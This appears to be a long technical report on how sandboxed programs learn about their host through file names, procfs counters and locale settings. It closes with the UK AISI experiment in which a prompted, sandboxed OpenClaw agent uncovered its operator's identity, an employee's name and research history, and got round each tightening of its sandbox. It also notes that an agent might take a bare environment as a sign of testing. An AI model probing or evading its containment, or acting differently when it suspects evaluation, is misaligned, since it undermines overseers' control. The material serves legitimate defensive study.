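H(0.05) = (0.05 × 4.32) + (0.95 × 0.074) ≈ 0.286 bits

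If the names are independent, these averages add up, so the 1,000 answers carry about 286 bits. Roughly 216 of those bits come from the 50 or so present names and 70 from the 950 absent ones. The total is an average over machines. An unusual machine with 80 of the names would yield about 414 bits.

Real names carry less than this because they are correlated. In general, the entropy of a set of answers is at most the sum of their separate entropies:

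H(X₁, …, Xₙ) ≤ H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ)

The two sides are equal only if the answers are independent. Answers about installed software rarely are, because one installer may create dozens of files and people in the same profession tend to use the same tools. If the 1,000 names came in 100 groups of ten that are always installed together, the last nine names in each group would add no information, and the average total would fall to about 29 bits.

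Partial correlation also reduces the total. Say a drawing program and its plug-in are each present on 5% of machines, and 80% of machines with the drawing program also have the plug-in. Once the observer knows whether the drawing program is there, checking for the plug-in adds about 0.12 bits on average instead of 0.29. A hostile program would therefore get more information from the same number of checks if the names it checked were only weakly correlated.

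### Existence leaks on iPhones and Macs

*OS-level Side Channels without Procfs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) is the most detailed published study of file-existence leaks. In tests on iOS 10.2.1, an app that asked whether a file outside its sandbox existed always got the answer "no". But the system took measurably longer to answer when the file existed, probably because it carried out extra permission checks. In these tests, the timing difference let the team tell existing files from missing ones with no false detections.

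iOS also protected apps' own folders by giving them random names of 32 hexadecimal digits, which an attacker could not realistically guess. The leak came from elsewhere. The system kept records for features such as notifications, and their names included the identifier of the app they belonged to. An unrelated app could therefore find out whether particular apps were installed, including a dating app for people with HIV, a pregnancy tracker and a diabetes diary. The method did not work for every app, because only some used the features that created these records. Of 150 apps that the team installed at random, 67 asked to send notifications.

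Media files had predictable names too, so Zhang and colleagues could learn how many photos and videos a user had and when, to the second, the user had recorded voice memos. Checking every possible memo time in a year took 80 minutes on an iPhone 7. The team got an app with this code through Apple's App Store review, then withdrew it.

Zhang and colleagues reported their findings in May 2017, and Apple fixed the leak by changing the kernel's file-system code. The team confirmed that the timing difference was gone in iOS 11. Apps could still use the function that checks for files for its ordinary purpose. Apple could hardly have removed the function, since 7,331 of the 7,418 apps in the study's sample contained it.

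The Android attacks that Zhang and colleagues review relied mainly on the system's process status files and on motion sensors, and did not depend on whether particular files existed.

Similar leaks have continued to appear in Apple's systems. *About the security content of macOS Sequoia 15.4* (2025) lists fixes for three of them. One flaw let an app check whether any path on the file system existed, and Apple fixed it with additional sandbox restrictions. Another let an app read the metadata of any file, and a third let an app list the user's installed apps. Apple also fixed the path-existence flaw in two older versions of macOS. The metadata flaw affected iPhones, iPads, Apple Watches and Apple TVs too.

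Severity scores are a poor guide to how serious these leaks were. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the path-existence flaw at 9.8 out of 10 (critical) in *CVE-2025-24249* (2025), and the flaw that exposed all file metadata at only 5.0 (medium) in *CVE-2025-24097* (2025). By Apple's descriptions, the flaw with the lower score disclosed more, because metadata includes whether a file exists. A score of 9.8 usually belongs to a flaw that lets a remote attacker take over a system, and Apple's description of the path-existence flaw mentions nothing like that.

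Apple's decisions better show how it regards such leaks. In iOS 9, it restricted a function that developers had misused to find out which apps a user had. In March 2026, Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.4 and iPadOS 26.4* (2026) listed four vulnerabilities that each let an app identify the user's installed apps. They were in the crash reporter, iCloud and a library for communication between processes. Apple does not explain how these leaks worked, and they may not have involved file paths. But they revealed the same information as the 2017 leak, and Apple treated that information as worth protecting even without any file contents.

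### Are names harmless without contents?

Polatel's and Salaün's comments on Landlock suggest that a leak of names is minor if file contents stay protected. This view is reasonable because a file's name and size do not give an attacker the password or source code inside it. A program that can look up names but cannot list them also has to guess each one, which is impractical when names are random, like those of iOS app folders.

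For some files, though, the name is the sensitive part. Someone who learns that a phone has an HIV dating app can harm the phone's owner without opening the app's files. As with the rare accounting package, a low average in bits hides the harm to the few people who have the app. Having to guess paths also protects them less than it seems to, since app identifiers, default folder names and photo numbers are public or easy to predict.

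An attacker whose program finds the settings folder of a particular cloud service can also infer which credentials the machine probably holds, and look for them if they gain wider access. On a company's machine, folder names may identify clients or unannounced products, and a hostile program with an approved network connection could send those names out without reading any documents.

The view that names are harmless is therefore reasonable for the exact-path rules that seal and Agent Safehouse use, which mostly cover directories whose names the program already has. It is much weaker for metadata access across the whole disk. On macOS, tools that only need to work out their own location can run with the narrower rules, so disk-wide access gives them more than they need.

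## What process and system status files reveal

A program that can only look up paths learns what is stored on a machine. If it can also read the kernel's status files, it learns what the machine is doing at that moment and can sometimes infer what the user is typing or reading. Ordinary software needs to read the contents of some of these files, so a sandbox that allows access only to metadata isn't enough.

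### Files that the kernel writes on request

When a program reads a file in procfs, the directory tree at /proc, the kernel generates the text from its current records instead of reading it from disk. Each running process has a numbered directory there, with files for its command line, memory use and processor time. Other files describe the whole machine, such as its total memory, load and time since startup. The kernel also generates the files in sysfs, at /sys, which describe devices and drivers, including temperature and power sensors.

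Sysctl values are named kernel settings and facts. On Linux they appear as files in a branch of procfs. macOS has no procfs, so programs read sysctl values through a system call. A Seatbelt policy can allow access to individual values by name.

The two Linux file trees have grown large partly because they are easy to extend. Gao, Gu and colleagues explain in *ContainerLeaks* that system calls have strict definitions that usually have to stay compatible with older programs, while kernel developers can add to the file trees more freely.

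The tools `ps` and `top`, which list running programs, read every process's directory. A language runtime may count the processors to decide how many threads to start, or check the memory to decide how much to claim. Most programs need much less than `ps` does. *Memento* (Jana and Shmatikov, 2012) examined 30 apps from a standard Android installation and found that 24 did not use procfs at all and the other six read only their own command line. For such programs, the incidental permission covers the program's own directory and perhaps a few totals. Information about other processes is mainly useful to monitoring tools.

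### Why a container sees part of the host

A namespace hides the host's figures from a container only if the kernel function behind a status file checks the reader's namespace. The functions for process directories make this check, so a container sees only its own processes. Functions without it give every reader the host's figures. For example, a container limited to 2 GB on a 64 GB machine will normally read that the machine has 64 GB, because control groups enforce the limit without changing the total in the status file.

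Gao and colleagues traced such leaks to two causes in the source code of Linux 4.7. First, some functions did not use a namespace that already existed. For example, a file of network priorities took its entries from the host's list of network devices, so a container could read all their names. Second, other parts of the kernel had no namespace to check. For example, the kernel gave containers the Intel processor's energy readings for the whole machine because it did not divide power use between them.

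Leaks of the first kind are easier to fix, and the kernel's maintainers quickly patched one that the team reported. Fixing the second kind requires new kernel code for each resource, and some quantities, such as temperature, are hard to divide between containers. *OSmosis* (Agrawal, Achermann and Seltzer, 2023) still lists as a weakness of containers the kernel state that namespaces fail to isolate. In a virtual machine, the guest kernel writes the status files, so they describe the guest. But Agrawal and colleagues warn that lightweight virtual machines rely on the host's drivers, which can also leak shared state.

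### Fixed facts and running counters

Some status values, such as the kernel version and the processor model, don't change while the machine is running, so a program learns all it can from them in one reading. If 90% of the servers in a data centre run the same kernel version, finding that version gives −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, of information. Gao and colleagues thought such facts would rarely help tell one cloud server from another. A kernel version can still help an attacker narrow down which published flaws the machine may have.

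Linux generates a random identifier each time it starts, which stays fixed until the next restart and identifies the machine almost perfectly. It has 122 random bits, and 30 would be enough to single out one machine in a billion. The identifier contains no information about the machine's owner, but two containers that read the same one are running on the same kernel.

Counters work differently. The total processor time a program has used reveals little by itself, but a reader can take it repeatedly and subtract. If C(t) is the counter's value at time t and the program reads it every Δ seconds, the differences are:

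dₖ = C(kΔ) − C((k − 1)Δ)

Each difference between successive counter readings measures the activity in one interval. If it is above zero, something happened, and its size may indicate what. Suppose a user presses a key within a given second, with every moment equally likely. Reading the counter every 10 milliseconds places the keypress in one of 100 intervals, which gives log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of information. Reading it every millisecond gives about 10 bits, and each further halving of the interval adds one more, as long as the counter updates that often. This information is about when the user pressed a key, and only some of it helps identify the key.

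According to Jana and Shmatikov, for a counter to leak information this way, its changes must correlate with something secret and the attacker must be able to observe them. A counter that looks harmless can meet both conditions.

### Keystrokes from process status

*Peeping Tom in the Neighborhood* (Zhang and Wang, 2009) showed that one user of a shared Linux machine could time another user's keystrokes from an ordinary account. At the time, all users could read the stack pointer in every process's status file. The stack pointer is an address in the memory where a program keeps track of the functions it is running. A text editor makes much the same series of system calls each time it handles a key, and the stack pointer takes characteristic values during that series. A second program could recognise those values by repeatedly reading the editor's status file.

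The attack measured the intervals between keystrokes in the text editor vim to within 1 millisecond. It caught every keystroke in vim and SSH while the processor was no more than 10% busy. In gedit, a graphical editor, it began to miss keystrokes once other programs used more than 2% of the processor. Zhang and Wang monitored three real servers for 72 hours and found that processor use was below 3.2% for 90% of the time, so these load limits were realistic for vim and SSH but borderline for gedit.

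The time between two keystrokes depends partly on which keys they are, so a statistical model can use the timings to rank the likely key sequences. Zhang and Wang tested three random eight-character passwords. Combining 50 recordings of each password reduced the search for it by a factor of 250 to 2,000, or about 8 to 11 bits. They also tested 39 short English words, and the right word was among the model's first 50 guesses 86% of the time.

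The password result depended on using passwords drawn from only 15 keys and a model trained on 45 timings of each of the 225 possible key pairs. An attacker with few samples of the victim's typing would do worse, though Zhang and Wang point out that people who share a machine often exchange emails and can see some of each other's commands, which could provide more samples.

All eight popular Linux distributions checked exposed the stack pointer. FreeBSD and OpenSolaris did not, but they published how much time the kernel had spent on each process, and for vim this rose with each keystroke. In *Security*, a message to the Linux kernel mailing list, Wagner (2009) asked whether anybody was working on the problem. Linux has since stopped showing users the stack pointers of other people's processes. The fix caused little disruption because, as Jana and Shmatikov note, other programs had no legitimate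 use for the value.

### Web pages from memory use

A process's memory size is harder to hide, since `ps` and `top` display it. Jana and Shmatikov showed that it can reveal which web page somebody is viewing. A browser requests memory from the kernel as it runs a page's scripts and draws its images, so the browser's memory size changes in a sequence that depends on the page. The attacker records these sequences for many pages in advance and compares them with the sequence from the victim's browser.

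The pair loaded the front pages of the 100,000 most popular websites. In Chrome, 43% of a random sample of 1,000 pages produced patterns that were consistent between visits and unlike those of any other page in the set. With a comparison set of 20,000 pages, the figure was 48%. When they set the matching threshold strictly enough to rule out false matches within the set, they recognised about a quarter of the distinguishable pages on every visit, or roughly one popular front page in eight.

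Those figures assume that the victim visits only pages in the set, since a page outside it could resemble one inside and cause a false match. In Firefox, the attack was reliable only for the first page after the browser started. It failed against a browser written in Java, which manages memory in a way that hides most changes from the kernel. Extensions that blocked ads or scripts also changed the patterns, so the attacker would have needed a separate collection of patterns for their users.

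Where the attack worked, it could reveal more than which page someone had visited. Memory use showed whether someone had logged in to a dating site, and which of several illnesses they had looked up on a health site. Paying members of the dating site saw no advertisements, so the absence of the separate process that displayed them identified those members. A medical-records site opened documents in a PDF reader whose command line contained the user's name, and on Linux any other user could also read that command line.

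In a public advisory, Jana and Shmatikov (2012) added that scheduling statistics reveal keystroke timings. A program waiting for a key doesn't use the processor, and the kernel counts each time the program wakes up to handle one. In the ten Linux intervals they published, the measured time was off by at most 2 milliseconds. Unlike the stack pointer, these statistics have an ordinary use in `top`.

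The recognition rates come from Chrome 13 and other browsers of that period, and may not hold for browsers in 2026. But desktop Linux still lets every user read the memory size of every process by default. Removing procfs would not necessarily prevent this. FreeBSD had already deprecated its version by 2012, but users could still get the same figures from `ps`.

### Identity, illness and location on Android

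Android runs each app as a separate Linux user, and any app could once read the public status files about all the others. *Identity, Location, Disease and More* (Zhou, Demetriou and colleagues, 2013) tested what an app with no permissions could learn from these files. One set recorded how many bytes each app had sent and received. Android published these counts so people could track their mobile data use, and hundreds of monitoring apps relied on them.

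The team's app read the counts ten times a second. When a user of the health app WebMD chose a medical condition, the phone exchanged messages whose lengths depended on the choice. On its test phone, the team could identify all 204 conditions in the app from the counts. Encrypting the messages would not have prevented this kind of leak, because the counts measure the messages' length, not their content.

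The counts also showed when somebody posted on Twitter. The team compared those times with public posts from the same city and looked for an account that had posted within a minute of each time. To find their own test account, they needed three posts in Urbana (population about 42,000), five in Bloomington (about 81,000), and nine in Chicago (2.7 million).

A simple model explains why so few were enough. Suppose a city has N active accounts, and each has a probability f of posting in any given two-minute window, independently of the others. After k observed posts, the expected number of other accounts that still match is about:

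N × fᵏ

With 10,000 accounts and f = 1%, about one other account still matches after two posts, and about 0.01 after three. Each post provides −log₂ 0.01, or 6.6 bits, of the roughly 13.3 bits needed to single out one account among 10,000. People tend to post at the same times of day, so in practice each post provides less information.

The third leak was the phone's location. A network file in procfs contained the hardware address of the Wi-Fi router the phone was using, and several companies keep databases that match such addresses to places. Zhou and colleagues report that they located all eight places they tested, with errors of up to 528 feet. But the database they used returned a location for only 32 of the 315 routers they recorded at those places, so it usually could not have located a phone connected to just one of them. These databases have had years to grow since then.

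### How Android and Apple responded

Android closed these leaks in stages. Since Android 7, released in 2016, an app cannot see other apps' process directories, and the standard interface for traffic counts shows an app only its own traffic. Since Android 10, released in 2019, apps cannot read the network branch of procfs, which contained the router's address.

Even with other processes hidden, an app could still read totals that included their activity. *ProcHarvester* (Spreitzer, Kirchengast and colleagues, 2018) automated the search for the remaining leaks. It triggered an event, such as an app launch, many times, recorded the procfs files that an ordinary app could still read, and used machine learning to find the ones that changed with the event. On Android 7, it was 96% accurate at identifying which of 100 apps was starting. It also found leaks on Android 8, which had restricted procfs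 further.

iOS has no procfs, which protected iPhone users from attacks on individual processes but not from inference based on totals for the whole device. Jana and Shmatikov noted in 2012 that iOS gave apps no memory figures for other processes, but did publish device-wide totals. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2018 study of iOS also uncovered the file-existence leak, applied machine learning to such totals for memory and network traffic. They could recognise which app was in use and which websites the user visited. Apple adopted some of their suggested countermeasures in iOS 11 and in the macOS version released the same year.

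### Host data in cloud containers

Cloud companies place containers from different customers on the same server, so a leaked total combines the activity of unrelated customers. In a 2017 study, Gao and colleagues read every file in procfs and sysfs both inside a container and on the host, then compared the results. Identical contents suggested that a file exposed the host's data to the container. They listed 21 leaking files or groups of files and looked for them in five commercial clouds, most recently in November 2016. Most were readable in most of the clouds. One provider had limited some of the files to show customers only their own processors and memory.

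The team then looked for leaks that would let a customer tell whether two containers were on the same server. Seventeen were specific enough to identify a machine. Nine others were not unique but changed over time, so two containers could record them simultaneously and compare the traces. The team ranked these nine by entropy, summing the entropies of the separate values in each file. This overstates the information in some files, because values such as free memory and memory in use are correlated.

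The researchers used such leaks to get three of their own containers onto one server in a commercial cloud. They also used the energy meter to track the power consumption of eight servers, which varied between 899 and 1,199 watts over a week. An attacker who wants to overload a data centre's power supply could wait for a peak caused by other customers. In the team's comparison, two well-timed bursts of heavy work pushed the servers to 1,359 watts, while nine bursts at regular intervals reached at most 1,280. The information reduced the work an attack required, but the experiment did not cause a power cut.

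Gao and colleagues proposed that providers first block the leaking files and that kernel developers then add the missing namespaces. They built a power namespace that showed each container an estimate of its own consumption with an error below 5%. They call the overhead trivial, but the overall benchmark score fell by 9.7% with one copy of the tests running, and a test of switching between processes slowed by 62%. Blocking a file has almost no downside by comparison, provided no software in the container needs it.

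### Default masks from 2023 to 2026

Container runtimes, the programs that start containers, block files by masking them, which means mounting something over a file or directory to conceal its contents (GitLab, *CVE-2025-31133*, 2025). That advisory concerns a flaw in the masking step that could let a program escape from its container. An operator can usually remove the masks for software that needs the files.

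A known leak can stay open for years, as the energy meter shows. Gao and colleagues reported their findings to Docker and the cloud providers before publishing. By 2019, researchers had realised that power readings could also help to attack encryption and the kernel's defences. According to Ecosyste.ms, a database of software advisories, Intel then made the readings coarser, and Linux has kept them from non-root users since version 5.10. But this restriction does not cover many containers, because programs in them often run as root. GitLab's *GMS-2023-6564* (December 2023) still listed the meter as readable by default in containerd, a widely used runtime. OSV, another database, has the same warning for Moby, the project behind Docker.

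Interrupt counts took even longer to be masked. An interrupt is a signal that a device, such as a keyboard or network card, uses to get the processor's attention. Zhang and Wang named these counts as a possible source of keystroke timings in 2009, and Gao and colleagues found them readable in all five clouds. In July 2025, Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, accepted saschagrunert's (2025) *Mask Linux thermal interrupt info in /proc and /sys*, which masks interrupt counts and records of processors slowing down because of heat by default. The stated reason was a possible side channel through temperature. Privileged containers, and those whose operators have removed the masks, remain exposed.

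The heat records have a separate path for each processor, so the runtime cannot use one fixed list of paths for every machine. In a request of the same title for the container-building tool Buildah, Scrivano calls this the main difficulty, because the longer list must not break the existing way of removing masks.

Masking works the opposite way from a deny-by-default sandbox, because the container can read everything in procfs and sysfs that the kernel allows except the paths somebody has recognised as dangerous. A new kernel file is therefore readable until somebody adds it to the list. The changes of 2023 and 2025 left the host's memory, load and uptime figures readable, although Gao and colleagues had found all three useful for matching containers to servers. Ordinary programs read these files, so masking them would break more software. The alternative is to substitute the container's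 own figures, as Sandlock does for memory.

Linux has had an option called hidepid for machines without containers since 2012. Administrators can use it to stop users from opening other users' process directories, or to hide those directories completely. It is off by default, and Jana and Shmatikov warn that showing users only their own processes breaks existing tools. The table compares hidepid with the defences that containers use.

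| Information | hidepid | Container's own process list | Current default masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes of other users | Hidden | Hidden if outside the container | No effect |
| Other processes of the same user | Visible | Hidden if outside the container | No effect |
| Host's memory, load and uptime | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Host's interrupt counts | Visible | Visible | Hidden in runtimes with the 2025 change |
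| Kernel version and processor model | Visible | Visible | Visible |

The second row matters most for coding agents on a personal computer. Their commands usually run under the user's own account, so hidepid doesn't hide the user's browser, editor or password manager from them. A path-based filter also has trouble separating these processes from the agent's, because the kernel assigns process numbers as programs start and the policy's author can't know them in advance. A separate process list solves this without breaking most build tools, which rarely need to see processes they didn't start. A program can still read the remaining totals repeatedly, and an agent may do so for hours.

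## What locale and time-zone data reveal

Almost no program works properly without locale data, which includes the files that describe languages, regional formats and time zones, and the setting that selects among them. If a sandbox blocks access to these files, a program may keep running but print wrong dates or garbled names, which can be harder to notice than a crash.

### Why almost every program reads locale data

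Most computers keep time as a count of seconds since the start of 1970 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's reference clock. To print a local date, a library function finds the machine's time-zone setting and reads the file for that zone, which lists the zone's offset from UTC and the dates when its clocks change. The function also needs the language and region settings to choose the month names and the order of day and month.

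Programs also need locale data to handle text. Swedish dictionaries put "ä" after "z" and German ones put it with "a", so a program that sorts names needs the locale to choose the right order. The locale also determines which bytes stand for which characters and which translation of an error message the user sees. An older set of common sandbox rules from Apple allows access to time-zone, language and text-encoding files, with a comment explaining that system libraries use them.

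### The database and the setting

| Data | Linux | macOS |
|---|---|---|
| Time-zone database | /usr/share/zoneinfo | /usr/share/zoneinfo and /private/var/db/timezone |
| Time-zone setting | /etc/localtime, or the variable TZ | /private/etc/localtime, or the variable TZ |
| Language and format data | /usr/share/locale and /usr/lib/locale | /usr/share/locale, /usr/share/icu and system libraries |
| Language setting | The variable LANG and others beginning LC_ | Global preferences files, or the same variables |

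The time-zone database covers the whole world and is nearly the same on every machine that runs the same version of an operating system, so finding Tokyo in it reveals nothing about the user. The time-zone setting selects one entry from the database, which reveals the location somebody configured the machine for. The language setting similarly suggests who uses the machine. Language data varies a little more between machines than time-zone data does, because some Linux systems install only the languages that somebody chose, and a list of those languages reveals the choice.

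On both systems, /etc/localtime is usually a symbolic link to a file in the database, and the path it points to includes the zone's name, such as America/New_York. A program that can see where the link points can learn the zone without opening the file. Mozilla's *Sandbox/OS X Rule Set*, an annotated policy, lets a program read only the link's metadata, which is still enough to reveal the zone.

Permission to read the whole time-zone database reveals less than permission to read only the zone file in use, because the narrower permission identifies the user's time zone. Agent Safehouse adds permissions for a link's real target, so its finished policy contains the zone's name, and anyone who posts that policy in a public bug report also discloses the zone. A confined program could also infer the zone by finding that it can open only that zone's file.

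On Linux, the language setting is normally stored in environment variables, which are named values that a process receives from the program that starts it. A file policy cannot hide these variables, so the operator has to change what the launcher passes on. On macOS, an older Chromium policy lets the browser read the global preferences files of both the machine and the user, which contain the preferred languages along with other preferences that apply to all of the user's apps.

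### How much the two settings reveal together

If 1 machine in 50 uses a certain time zone, learning that a machine uses it gives log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits of identifying information. Learning that it uses a language found on 1 machine in 20 gives log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits. If time zone and language were independent, the combination would give about 10 bits and match 1 machine in 1,000.

Time zone and language are correlated, because people in the same place tend to use the same languages. If 60% of the machines in that zone use the language, learning the language once the zone is known adds only −log₂ 0.6, or 0.7 bits. Together they give about 6.4 bits, enough to narrow a set of machines to about one in 83.

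An unusual combination of time zone and language can reveal more than the separate figures suggest. If only 1 in 1,000 machines in the zone uses the language, finding it adds about 10 bits, bringing the total to 15.6 bits. Correlation between the two settings reduces the average information across all machines, but the machine of an emigrant or an employee posted abroad can still stand out.

### What browser studies have measured

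Websites can read a browser's language, time zone and other attributes and combine them to recognise the browser later without cookies. Studies of this technique, called browser fingerprinting, provide most of the published measurements of how much locale settings reveal.

*How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (Eckersley, 2010) reports on the fingerprints of browsers that visited a test site called Panopticlick. The fingerprints carried at least 18.1 bits of identifying information, so at best one in 286,777 other browsers would share a given fingerprint. Mozilla lists the study's figures as 3.04 bits for the time zone and 13.9 for fonts.

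Andriamilanto, Allard and colleagues (*A Large-scale Empirical Analysis of Browser Fingerprints Properties for Web Authentication*, 2020) collected fingerprints from nearly 2 million browsers on a popular French website and compared them with earlier studies. They report each entropy as a fraction of the maximum possible for the number of fingerprints, and multiplying by that maximum gives the bits in the table. The most recent row comes from Berke, Bacis and colleagues (*How Unique is Whose Web Browser?*, 2024), who paid US participants to take a survey and asked permission to record their browsers' attributes.

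| Study | Sample | Time zone (bits) | Language (bits) | Fonts (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panopticlick, 2010 | 470,161 browsers | 3.04 | Not listed separately | 13.9 |
| AmIUnique, 2016 | 118,934 fingerprints | 3.3 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| Andriamilanto and colleagues, 2016–17 | 4.1 million fingerprints, French site | 0.18 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Berke and colleagues, 2023 | 8,400 US users | 2.06 | 1.73 | Not analysed |

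The time-zone figures differ so much mainly because the studies sampled different populations. Nearly everyone who visited the French site was in the same zone, while the US has several. How evenly people are spread across the possible values matters more than the number of values. Berke and colleagues found 264 language settings and only 49 time zones, but language carried less information because so many people had the same setting.

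The font figures fell partly because browsers dropped plug-ins such as Flash, which researchers had used in early studies to read the list of installed fonts. Andriamilanto and colleagues later had to infer the presence of 66 fonts from the size of text on the page. Berke and colleagues collected fonts but left them out of their analysis because browsers now return less useful lists.

The largest recent study is by Bacis, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Web Fingerprinting Risk*. Its abstract gives the sample as tens of millions of Chrome browsers, although its methods section gives fewer than 10 million. The study covered 161 browser functions, including those that return the language and keyboard layout, but none that returns the time zone, so it can't update the time-zone figures. It contributes a better treatment of correlation. For two attributes X and Y:

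H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − I(X; Y)

The last term, the mutual information, is how much knowing one attribute reveals about the other, on average. It is zero if the two are independent. Bacis and colleagues found high mutual information between language and keyboard layout, since manufacturers often design layouts for a particular language. Earlier studies that added up entropies without subtracting this term may therefore have greatly overstated the total. Applied to the US sample of Berke and colleagues, the formula gives at most 2.06 + 1.73, or about 3.8 bits, for time zone and language together.

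Language and time-zone settings can reveal sensitive traits even when they carry only a few bits of information. In the US sample, 11% of participants were Hispanic, but among those whose browser listed US Spanish the share was over 45%. Time zone reduced the uncertainty about a participant's race by 3.0% and about Hispanic origin by 2.3%. These reductions were small, but larger than those from any of the other 12 attributes.

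### What carries over to sandboxes

The information a setting reveals is calculated the same way for a sandboxed program, and it still depends on the population. The values measured in browser studies don't transfer as easily, because none of those studies sampled developers' laptops or cloud servers. Many servers run on UTC, for example, so reading a server's time zone would usually reveal almost nothing. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on web tracking, says it remains unclear whether findings about uniqueness generalise even across devices and groups of web users.

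A sandboxed program can also have more direct access to fonts than a web page. Browsers can give a page a fixed or shortened list of fonts, but a program that can list the font folders sees every font in them. The older Chromium policy allowed the browser to read the user's own font folder. For programs with this kind of access, the high font entropies from the plug-in era may be a better guide than recent ones, though nobody appears to have measured this for sandboxes.

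The adversary's aims also differ. A website tries to recognise returning visitors and already sees a network address, which often indicates a rough location. A sandboxed program without network access can't see one, so the time zone may be its best evidence of where it is. But if the program can see the user's account name, it hardly needs a fingerprint to tell machines apart.

Time-zone and locale settings contain little information, but attackers have used them to choose victims without needing to identify anyone. In March, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported on malware that destroyed data if the machine's time zone and locale matched Iran. According to Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido, if the malware had access to a Kubernetes cluster, it wiped every machine in the cluster. Otherwise, it wiped only the local machine.

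Legitimate software has used the time zone in a similar way. Kocpc's *Claude Code Found to Have Hidden Chinese User Detection Mechanism* describes code in one version of Claude Code that checked whether the system's time zone was one of two in China. The check ran only when the user connected through a proxy. Anthropic called this an experiment to prevent abuse, and it-daily reports that the code was already due for removal. Time zone is weak evidence of nationality, since a check like this would match a foreigner living in Shanghai and miss a Chinese user in London.

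### What a neutral setting breaks

The simple remedy is to give every sandboxed program the same language and set its time zone to UTC. The program can still read the whole database, and only the setting changes. This protects more than loading the locale data before confinement begins, because preloading leaves the true setting in the program's memory.

Linux's traditional neutral locale, C, sorts text by byte value, so "Zebra" comes before "apple". Some programs also mishandle accented letters under it. The C.UTF-8 variant fixes most of the character problems but keeps the simple sorting and untranslated messages. These are often an advantage when compiling code or running tests, because the output no longer depends on whose machine produced it.

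Reporting a neutral time zone causes more trouble when people have to act on the times they see. Firefox has an optional privacy setting that hides the user's time zone, and for years it made the browser report UTC. In the Mozilla bug report *Make UTC Timezone Spoofing optional when privacy.resistfingerprinting = true*, emceeaich pointed out that web pages then show misleading times. Another Mozilla bug report describes a file saved at 12:56 that appeared as 19:56 in the window for choosing an attachment. A third user, whose browser sometimes switched to UTC because of an unexplained fault, told Mozilla they had booked shared car journeys for the wrong time.

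Mozilla's *Firefox expands fingerprint protections*, which describes the protections in Firefox 145 (November 2025), explains that calendar, scheduling and conferencing tools need the real time zone. The new protections limit other information, such as fonts and hardware details, and Mozilla says they nearly halved the share of users who looked unique. A browser can therefore become much harder to fingerprint without hiding the time zone.

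### What a neutral setting may reveal

A neutral value hides a machine only if many ordinary machines have the same one. UTC is common on servers but unusual on personal computers, so a program that finds it on a Mac laptop may suspect a sandbox. If 1 Mac in 200 used UTC, finding it would give about 7.6 bits of information. Most of that would be about the sandbox and not its owner, but it could still affect what a hostile program does next. An AI agent might also take a bare environment as a sign that somebody is testing it.

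Some websites have treated UTC as suspicious. In 2023, ke5trel reported in *kasada.io anti-bot protected sites (eg nike.com, twitch.tv) fail login* that Firefox users on Linux could not log in to Nike or Twitch while the browser reported UTC. Logins also failed with Firefox's privacy protections off if the browser ran in UTC, but they worked in other time zones, even ones that didn't match the network address. Firefox 128 changed the time zone these protections report from UTC to Atlantic/Reykjavik. Iceland's clocks match UTC all year, and Mozilla's developers expected sites to block this zone less often. But few people live in Iceland, so the zone combined with a network address outside Iceland suggests that the visitor is using Firefox's protections.

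AI agents that browse the web show the same pattern. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded the browser attributes of seven such agents. Manus, which runs in the cloud, reported UTC and no installed fonts, and ChatGPT Agent reported only one font, Calibri. Skyvern, running on the researchers' own Mac, reported New York time although the Mac was set to Los Angeles time. New York is a plausible zone for an American user, and reporting it hides the owner's location, but Skyvern gave the same replacement values on Linux, so they helped to identify it as Skyvern.

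A neutral setting is a sensible default for coding agents, because their tools mostly work with any valid setting. It is much less suitable for an assistant that books meetings, which needs the user's time zone to do its job. An operator who sets the sandbox to UTC also has to check whether the agent can learn the user's time zone in other ways. According to a copy of OpenClaw's documentation hosted by openskynet, the agent software includes the user's time zone in the model's instructions and takes it from the host if nobody has set one. Git also records the author's offset from UTC with every commit, so the project folder may contain the information that the operator removed from the settings.

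## What an AI agent can infer by combining small facts

If a sandbox's time zone is set to UTC but the project's git history shows another offset, a program that reads both can infer that somebody has probably replaced the setting. AI agents are well suited to such comparisons because they can read unfamiliar text and relate it to what they learned in training.

### The OpenClaw experiment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, tried this on its own research platform. Its staff ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and prompted it to find out as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it (*What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, April 2026). They blocked external network access except through internal proxies that passed the agent's requests to language models. *How OpenClaw Escaped Its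 Sandbox Without Escaping* (Pignati, 2026), published by the security company NeuralTrust, reports that the sandbox was a Docker container in Amazon's cloud. The agent did not exploit a software flaw or leave the container.

The agent identified AISI by name and worked out the full name of the employee running the agent. It also identified the cloud provider, the hardware, and how AISI routes and authenticates requests to models. One request to the model service returned the names of over a thousand fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose). The agent used these names to reconstruct an accurate timeline of AISI's research themes.

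AISI tightened the sandbox after each round of prompting, and the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. According to Pignati, AISI first replaced some revealing names with generic ones and added a proxy that held the real credentials, so that the agent saw only dummy ones. The agent then used tools already in the container to connect directly to services and read their certificates, which contained AISI's domain name. AISI responded by forcing all outside traffic through the proxy, but the agent could still request the list of models. Finally, AISI limited the proxy to requests that generate content. Pignati reports no further rounds, so it is unclear how well the final version would have stopped the agent.

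### Which permissions gave the information away

| What the agent learnt | Where it found it | Kind of permission | Did names give it away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Network settings and certificates | Incidental for the settings, over-broad for direct connections | Yes |
| The operator's full name | Name-resolution settings | Incidental | Yes |
| The cloud provider and hardware | Hardware identifiers and version strings | Incidental | Mostly not |
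| The route and authentication of model requests | The agent's own configuration files | Incidental | Partly |
| The research timeline | The model service's list of models | Over-broad, alongside a task permission | Yes |

AISI did not test these permissions by removing them one at a time, so this classification relies on what such software normally needs. OpenClaw has to read its configuration to start, and it needs name-resolution settings to find the model service. Another sandbox could provide neutral versions of both, so these permissions are incidental.

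Access to the model is a task permission, because an AI agent cannot work without a model. But the agent only needed the service to generate text, and AISI could block the list of models without blocking text generation. The direct connections were also broader than necessary once the proxy was in place. The most informative single source was therefore unnecessary for the task, but it came with a permission the task needed, so a review limited to incidental permissions would have missed it.

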